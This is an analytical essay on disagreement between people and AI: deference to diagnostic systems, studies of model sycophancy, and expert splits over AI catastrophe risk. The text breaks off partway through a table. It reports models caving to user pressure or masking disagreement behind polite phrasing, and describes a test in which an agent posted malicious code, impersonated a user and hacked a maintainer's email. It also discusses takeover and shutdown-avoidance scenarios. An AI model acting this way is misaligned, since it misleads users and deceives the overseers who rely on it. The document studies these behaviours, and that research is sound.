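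People may not always discount advice on questions that lack a checkable answer. Bailey and colleagues found that when judges knew nothing special about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. However, the second group includes tasks such as rating a service or forecasting share prices, and people can change their minds about a hotel far more easily than about abortion.

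## How should people and AI systems respond when they disagree with each other?

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding in the gut who comes to hospital short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lungs. A computer system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor is worried about bleeding and would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. In the example, the system performs about as well as human doctors, so if it were a colleague, the doctor would be disagreeing with a peer.

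### Which marks of a peer carry over?

Pozzi and colleagues point out that definitions of a peer that mention intelligence or freedom from bias are hard to apply to software. Definitions based on reliability alone are easier to apply, and they don't require us to decide whether the system is an instrument or an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a system could be both.

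A hospital can often measure a diagnostic system's reliability better than a doctor's, by running the system on thousands of old scans whose correct diagnoses are known. Under Elga's rule, the doctor needs to know how often the system is right when the two disagree. Suppose both have judged whether each of 1,000 scans shows a clot. The doctor misjudged 100 scans and the system misjudged 50, including 30 that both misjudged. They therefore disagreed on 90 scans, and the system was right on 70 of them. The next time they disagree, the doctor should be about 78% confident in the system's answer, which is well below the system's overall accuracy of 95%. The 78% figure applies only to patients like those in the test.

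Other criteria for being a peer are harder to apply to AI systems. Two doctors can look at the same notes and question each other, but a doctor and an AI system have partly different evidence. The system compares the patient with many similar patients, while the doctor can hear about the patient's bad experience with blood thinners. The system may also be unable to explain its recommendation. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but these may not be what produced its answer.

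If a second doctor independently recommends blood thinners, the patient has more reason to take them. Agreement from a second copy of the same AI system adds almost nothing, because the copy will make nearly the same mistakes. A different system may add more, depending on how closely its errors correlate with the first system's.

In the clot case, both sides accept the diagnosis but disagree about treatment, on which clinical guidelines give no definite answer, so a good record of diagnosis would not settle the dispute. Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that doctors should defer to the system, overrule it or ask another doctor. They add that both sides may be wrong, or each partly right.

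An independent check can settle some questions without anyone having to decide who is the better judge. In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. A mathematician who doubts such a proof doesn't have to compare her record with the system's, since the checker will accept or reject the proof whoever wrote it. She still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, and she could disagree with the system about that.

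### Replacing your judgement or adding to it

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what you should do when an AI system is clearly more reliable than you are. AI preemptionism, as he calls it, is the view that the system's answer should replace your own reasons. The main argument for this view is based on track records. If the system is right in 78% of your disagreements and you always adopt its answer, you will also be right in 78% of them. If you overrule it in a random quarter of them, you will be right in only 64%. Overruling the system improves your accuracy only if you are right more than half the times you do it.

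Lange objects that a good record can make a system look infallible, so that users assume it has already considered everything they know. A doctor who stops thinking about the patient may also lose the skill needed to notice the system's mistakes. He therefore proposes that the system's output should count as one reason among others. You should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider your deference in four situations:

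- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
- You have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Under the fourth condition, the doctor can consider what the patient said about blood thinners. But when none of the conditions holds, you defer, as preemptionism recommends, so the proposal involves less weighing of reasons than its description suggests. The third condition also doesn't settle the hardest case, in which you are about as reliable as the system. Your own disagreement then triggers the condition, and you still have to decide how to respond to a peer.

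The proposal is also easy to abuse, because someone who wants to overrule a system can usually think of something it may have missed. A hospital could guard against this by recording how often doctors who overrule the system turn out to be right.

### What is a user's objection worth?

The reverse problem arises when a user rejects a language model's answer. Suppose a model recommends a dose of a drug. One user asks, "Are you sure?" Another says that she is a pharmacist and that the dose is wrong. A third points out that the dose is for adults and the patient is a child.

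The first user's question is evidence of a mistake only if users challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and users challenge 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A challenge then halves the odds that the answer is right, so the model's confidence should fall from 90% to about 82%. The pharmacist's objection is stronger evidence because pharmacists are usually right about doses, although the model may not be able to verify that she is a pharmacist. The third user has given a reason that the model can assess without knowing who the user is.

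Now suppose the model is 90% reliable on some kind of yes-or-no question and a user is 60% reliable. The user has worked out an answer separately, and it is the opposite of the model's. If their errors are independent, the user is right 60% of the time whether the model is right or wrong. The probability that the model is right is then:

P(model is right, given the disagreement) = 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

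The model should therefore keep its answer and become slightly less confident in it. It should switch only if the user is more than 90% reliable.

The model's and the user's errors may not be independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the model gets 10 wrong and the user gets 40 wrong, including 8 of the model's 10. They then disagree on 34 questions, and the model is right on 32 of them, or 94%, compared with 90% overall, so a disagreement should make it more confident. In the worst case for the model, the user gets all 10 of those questions right. They then disagree on 50, and the model is right on 40, or 80%. So at these error rates, the model should keep its answer however their errors are related.

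Repeating an objection adds little evidence. A model that treated each repetition as a new, independent opinion would multiply its odds by two thirds each time, and six objections from the same user would lower its confidence from 90% to 44%.

### How often do models give way?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a view because the user holds it. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy increased with model size and with training on human feedback, and Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to people's preference for answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families at successive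 stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version trained further to act as an assistant sometimes did.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in an early experiment by Laban and colleagues reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "Are you sure?" The 2026 study put more varied challenges to 14 newer models, which kept their original claim in 65% of replies and dropped it in 15%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing which claims were true.

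*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) removes this uncertainty by using engineering problems that the models had already solved. When a student presented a correct solution but said it was wrong, models with downloadable weights rejected the solution 34.6% of the time.

Giving way can also correct mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of 1,000 questions correctly. When it had room to write out its reasoning before answering again, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers (about 90) and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones (about 147), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When it had to reply in at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

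Lee derives a rule for when such challenges help. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3-4B, the change in accuracy is positive as long as the initial accuracy is below about 76%. A model that started above that level and responded to disagreement in the same way would become less accurate, because it would have more right answers to lose.

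*Not One Belief*, by contrast, reports that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. This may be because its questions had short, factual answers. A model can find a slip in its reasoning by working through the problem again, but more thinking may not help if it doesn't know a composer's name.

A challenge can prompt a model to check its work even when the challenge is not evidence of a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that models differ greatly in whether they do this. When a user stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points.

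Models can also hold on to errors. When Huang and Zhang inserted an incorrect calculation as Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model failed to correct the result in 43% of replies to one kind of objection and 62% of replies to another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models both became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it and gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes's rule would. People in advice experiments tend to give opposing advice too little weight.

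The wording of an objection also affects whether a model changes its answer. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared a user who stated the opposite opinion with one who only expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini was 38 points more likely to change its answer when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more likely when the user expressed doubt. Haiku 4.5 was affected more by doubt, which added 22 points, than by the opposite opinion, which added 13. Across ten models, how easily a model gave in to an opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it gave in to doubt, so no single score can measure how sycophantic a model is.

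New arguments should count for more than bare opinions, but only if they are good. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), users suggested wrong answers to probability problems in three ways. The most disruptive reduced the models' performance by 34%, and the other two by 11% and 7%. Some of the models that solved the problems best unaided were highly vulnerable to misleading justifications written by another model.

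### Can training make models less sycophantic without making them stubborn?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to users mainly because they give too much weight to claims in a conversation, whoever makes them. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it adopted the user's mistake. Models also followed apparently credible sources more often than they followed users, as they should.

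In one test where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many good corrections.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small models. When a user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers on average. On one set of fact-checking questions, training reduced this rate by 33 percentage points for Llama 3.1, but the model also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received real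 evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped, but did not always remove the conflict.

A better test measures how far each reply departs from the Bayesian answer. *BASIL* (2025) uses this test and finds that sycophancy sometimes brings a model closer to the right credence by accident. If a model gives evidence too little weight, a user who favours the correct conclusion can push it in the right direction. The model is still moving to agree with the user rather than weighing the evidence properly, so a user with the opposite opinion would push it further from the truth.

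### Agreeing with a claim and following an instruction

A model can write a speech for a debating club without endorsing it. Following an instruction becomes a problem when the user needs the truth and the model accepts a false assumption without mentioning it. For example, someone might ask for a savings plan that relies on an investment never losing money. In a good reply, the model would question that assumption, even though the user asked only for a plan.

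*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed confidence follows the user's, in log-odds. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0, and one that moves as far as the user does scores 100. The paper scores conversation and instructions separately, and counts only instructions for which the truth clearly matters. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 28. For instructions, Claude Fable 5 scored 19, and the developers' flagship models scored between 17 and 70.

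For example, suppose a model expresses 50% confidence in a claim when the user seems undecided. If the user instead seems 90% sure, a model with a score of 28 would express about 65% confidence, and a model with a score of 70 about 82%. All 18 models in the study deferred more to instructions, so a test that uses only conversations will miss much of the problem.

Politeness can also hide what a model is claiming. Alnasser and colleagues found that 59% of the replies containing an apology kept the original claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often obscure their disagreement with agreeable phrases, and that the wording of a correction is related to how well it changes people's beliefs. A user who reads "You're right to question that" may not notice that the model still disagrees.

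### Should an AI agent always obey its own doubts?

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may also have to settle a conflict within itself. In an example from Agolli, an agent reasons correctly that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning. The agent is in much the same position as Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia.

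A designer could add a veto that makes the agent drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli argues that this can throw away good information if the process that keeps or drops conclusions can use a signal that isn't available to the self-assessment. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have all received warnings, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The agent keeps a conclusion when the hidden signal is present, while its self-assessment approves a conclusion when a separate check gives a favourable result.

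| Hidden signal | Separate check | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto would change the outcome only for the 101 in the second row, which the agent would otherwise keep, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37. A reviewer's overall record can therefore be a poor guide to who is right in a disagreement, as the doctor's and the system's records were.

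The result depends on these invented numbers. The veto would improve the agent's score if keeping an unsound conclusion were twice as bad as keeping a sound one was good. Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works this way. He cites a study in which a simple program that read a model's internal states detected the model's wrong answers better than the model did when asked. But the study didn't test whether the reasoning behind the answers was sound, and it didn't show that the model used the information in its internal states.

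Agolli recommends treating a negative self-assessment as a reason to check a conclusion before reporting it. If each check deducts 0.2 points and always detects unsound reasoning, checking the 101 disputed conclusions scores about 37 points, compared with 13 for reporting them all unchecked and 0 for dropping them. A designer could also include the hidden signal in the self-assessment, which would then rate each disputed conclusion about 56% likely to be sound, the confidence a calibrationist would recommend.

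## What should one believe about AI catastrophe when the experts are split?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can test experts on past cases as a hospital tests a diagnostic system on old scans. People who have studied the subject for years disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about which of them are qualified to judge.

### The split in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world, and that anyone would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues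 at full speed. In a podcast published the following week, he said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, told the same audience that he had not expected superintelligence to come so soon and that nobody yet knows how to make sure people stay in control of it. Shivaune Field (2026) reports his remarks in *'Sock puppets'*.

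That week, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations change too slowly for the effects to arrive all at once. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, with making AI systems share our goals as only one part.

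The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with top forecasting records. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. When asked to assume it would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

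These opinions conflict less directly than they seem. The survey's published highlights give no probability of catastrophe, and someone can expect AI to be good on balance while thinking there is a 5% chance of disaster. A takeover in Christiano's sense also need not kill everyone. But the expectations do differ. In an earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

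### A tournament that persuaded almost nobody

The best-documented comparisons of the two camps' risk estimates are older. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the two kinds of group for another round of debate and new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

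The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including those with survivors, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

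To find out, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to identify what they disagreed about and what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project, which took place in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers found them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism movement.

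Over eight weeks, the sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

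| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
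| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

In advice experiments, people typically move about 39% of the way towards someone else's estimate. Measured in percentage points, the concerned group's median moved 20% of the way towards the sceptics' median, while the sceptics' median moved less than 0.1% of the way towards the concerned group's. If we compare odds instead, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as a doubling, the concerned group moved about 5% of the way and the sceptics about 3%.

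Even this movement did not come entirely from argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to the recent release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared. Researchers in other fields also report limited changes of mind after such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

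### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers might change people's forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant whose credence in catastrophe is 25%. This participant sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the credence to 6.2%. Otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, must still be 25%, but the participant expects to learn something from the answer.

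One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

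The gap would stay so wide partly because the groups wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in making AI share human goals. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would develop lethal technologies or try to gain power in harmful ways. Commonly discussed near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. Whether their own peers would change their minds was very informative for both groups.

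Some evidence of the kind the sceptics asked for has since appeared. In his lectures, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. It then created a second identity, posing as a user, to persuade the code's maintainer that the change was reasonable, and it hacked the maintainer's email. This is a striking case of deception, but it does not show that the agent could copy itself or resist a shutdown.

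The two groups agreed much more closely about the chance that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. This suggests that they disagree mainly about how soon and how suddenly AI could do such damage. But the similarity of their estimates is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because people with very little idea what will happen over a thousand years may all say something like a third.

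Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining dispute to starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They had some reason to, because if each of five steps is 80% likely given the earlier ones, there is only a 33% chance that all five are true. The concerned group can reply that catastrophe could happen in several ways, and that a 33% chance would still be alarming. The two groups differ over standards as well as facts, but their disagreement is not deep in Fogelin's sense, because both could name evidence that would shift their views.

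### Can either camp dismiss the other?

People on each side often argue that the other side's opinions deserve little weight. Under Independence, they may do this only for reasons that do not depend on their own conclusion about AI risk.

Worried experts often say that sceptics don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with methods for overseeing very capable AI agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems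 that behave badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the methods well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

This charge is independent of the dispute, because you can find out what someone has read without deciding whether AI is dangerous. But it explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about the risks. Nor does knowing a field's terms show that its claims are true, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do. Field also gave each expert a short article to read, and none of the articles clearly changed opinions. The charge does not apply to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration,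 who could summarise the other side's arguments well and still gave catastrophe a chance of 0.12%.

Sceptics similarly complain that worried people lack technical knowledge. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning. But Hinton and Christiano have this knowledge, and many superforecasters lack it. One sceptic in the collaboration, asked to forecast the price of computing power, admitted that the question was completely outside their area of expertise. This charge is also harder to assess independently of the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which knowledge matters. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions will determine how quickly AI changes the world, an expert on hospitals or armies may be better placed than someone who trains neural networks.

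Selection also affects both camps. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so a poll of safety researchers will show a lot of fear. This is a good reason not to count their agreement as many separate judgements, but it does not show that any one of them reasons badly. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about the next year or two, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is often right. That may have selected people who are slow to expect upheavals. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration also chose both groups for their strong disagreement, so 20% and 0.12% are not estimates of what experts or forecasters in general believe. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

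Critics of the warnings often point to money and power. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also said that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote OpenAI. Some people who doubt the warnings have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are writing a book about their own view. On a scale from 1 to 5, engineers and researchers in industry gave an average of 3.57 to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers, whose jobs depend on there being a risk, gave it 1.57.

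We can usually establish who pays someone without settling the dispute, but we often can't tell which way being paid biases them. An AI company gains if people think its product is powerful and loses if they think it will kill them, so a critic can attribute either a warning or a reassurance to self-interest. These charges don't justify dismissing a whole camp, though each can justify giving some people's opinions less weight.

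### How have the forecasts turned out?

A forecasting record is the best independent evidence of reliability, and each side has cited the other's record against it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

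| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, so they are far from independent, and the true factor may be closer to the two to four that each result gives by itself. AI has continued to advance faster than forecast. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize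 problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

But experts do not always have the better record. They were more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about two climate technologies, green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress in an earlier contest on AI benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more. Over all 38 questions in the tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

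The institute found that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters did not tend towards one view of existential risk. This does not prove that skill fails to carry over to long-term forecasts, since 38 questions are a small sample and participants differed little in accuracy. But nobody can use the tournament to show that the more reliable forecasters are on their side.

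There are also good reasons to doubt that a good record on short-range forecasts would carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Most forecasting research covers political questions that are settled within two years. Always predicting no change does well on such questions, but it would miss any catastrophe. Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting how it will affect society. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, forecast how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says that the forecast has held up surprisingly well. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, while those about social effects were not even in the right direction overall, as Kokotajlo conceded.

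The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about something the sceptics already accept. It should make sceptics expect such AI sooner and so raise their estimates of the risk before 2100. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would try to harm people, or whether we could stop it.

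### Combining 20% and 0.12%

If you cannot judge the arguments yourself and think the two groups are equally reliable, averaging their final median forecasts would put your credence in an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 10%. Geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 1.7%. Multiplicative pooling gives only 0.03%, but it assumes that both groups started at even odds and then found separate evidence against a catastrophe. If both had started at 1% instead, multiplicative pooling would give about 2.9% once corrected for that starting point.

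Averaging and geometric pooling give almost the same answer for credences of 0.7 and 0.9. Here they differ by a factor of six because one credence is more than 160 times the other. With a gap that large, the average is roughly half the larger credence, however low the smaller one is. One sceptic finished the project at 0.0001%. Pairing that figure with 20% still gives an average of 10%, but geometric pooling now gives 0.05%. So including the sceptics lowers the average, but how low their credences are barely affects it. Geometric pooling gives great influence to anyone who states a much smaller number, even though few people could say what evidence would justify 0.0001% rather than 0.12%.

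I think averaging fits this dispute better, at least for an outsider. The two groups seem to have different pictures of how the world works, and you are unsure which is right. If 20% and 0.12% are equally likely to be the correct figure on the evidence, your credence should be about 10%. If you put 90% of your trust in the sceptics, it should be about 2%. To get below 1%, you would have to be about 96% sure that the sceptics' figure is right.

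The same reasoning shows how little weight the sceptics gave to the other side. If they had thought there was a 1% chance that 20% was the right figure, their own credence should have been at least 0.2%. Since it was 0.12%, they could have given the 20% figure at most a 0.6% chance of being right. The concerned group's 20% is compatible with giving the other side much more weight. Someone whose own reasoning pointed to 40%, and who then gave the sceptics equal weight, would end up at about 20%.

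A defender of geometric pooling can answer that this treats one of the two figures as exactly right, when the truth may lie in between. The groups also had much the same information after eight weeks of sharing arguments, and Dietrich and List consider geometric pooling suitable in that situation. We could settle the matter with the Bayesian method if we knew how often each group gives such figures when a catastrophe follows and how often it gives them when none does, but there are no past cases to count.

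### What the rival views advise

On the right-reasons view, whoever judged the evidence correctly in 2023 was entitled to ignore the other side. That fits how the participants behaved, but at most one group can have been entitled to do so, since even if permissivism is true, 0.12% and 20% cannot plausibly both be rational responses to the same evidence. Both groups may have misjudged the evidence. The view is also no help to a voter or a minister, who would have to work out the right answer before knowing which group, if either, was entitled to ignore the other.

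The total evidence view gives more usable advice, because it asks you to consider the arguments as well as the opinions. No argument about AI risk is as conclusive as the arithmetic on a restaurant bill, so other people's opinions should count for a good deal, though less than their number suggests when they come from the same community. Since 2023, AI has improved much faster than forecasters expected, so a sceptic who assumed that the world changes slowly should have become more worried. But this does not show that companies, armies and governments will change as fast as the technology, and Kapoor and colleagues rely on those institutions changing slowly. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks that none of their arguments is decisive and that they must allow that the people they doubt may be right.

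Calibrationism holds that your confidence should match the reliability of people like you on questions like this one. Someone who gives catastrophe a chance of 0.12% should expect to be wrong about once in 830 such judgements, and nobody has made enough of them to know whether they are that reliable. The concerned group has no relevant record either. If your reasoning is no better than chance, calibrationism implies that you should return to the probability you had before you started, but the two groups disagree about that too. Counting past technologies gives a very low starting probability, since none has wiped us out, while counting species that met a more intelligent one gives a high probability. Calibrationism is therefore a better argument against extreme confidence than for any particular figure.

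For an outsider who gives both groups serious weight, a probability of AI catastrophe between 2% and 10% seems easier to defend than either median, although the figures come from a small group of people chosen for their disagreement in 2023.

Christiano's forecasts will be easier to test than forecasts for 2100. Suppose you think he and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic thinks a takeover in the next few years is practically impossible. If Christiano gives it a 10% chance in the next year, an uneventful year should lower your credence that he is right from 50% to only about 47%. He gave a takeover about an even chance within three years of development at full speed, so three such years without one should lower your credence to 33%. If governments or companies slow development down, as he hopes, you will learn less even from three uneventful years.

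## What should be done while the experts stay split?

A minister who suspends judgement about AI catastrophe still has to decide whether to pay for precautions, just as the doctor who could not tell whether surgery or medication was better still had to decide how to treat the patient. Waiting for the experts to agree is a choice to go without the precautions for now.

When you move halfway towards someone's opinion, there isn't always a halfway course of action to take. A low credence doesn't settle what to do either. For example, most people who insure their homes against fire are almost certain there won't be one this year.

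### What each credence advises

The standard rule is to choose the option with the best expected value. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs a fixed share, c, of the loss the catastrophe would cause, L. If your credence in the catastrophe is p, your expected loss without the precaution is p × L, and the precaution costs c × L. You should therefore take it if:

p > c

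In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptical group's final median forecast was 0.12%. Averaging it with the concerned group's final median gives a credence of about 10%, while geometric pooling gives 1.7%.

| Cost of the precaution | Credence of 10% | Credence of 1.7% | Credence of 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the loss | Take it | Take it | Decline it |
| 5% of the loss | Take it | Decline it | Decline it |

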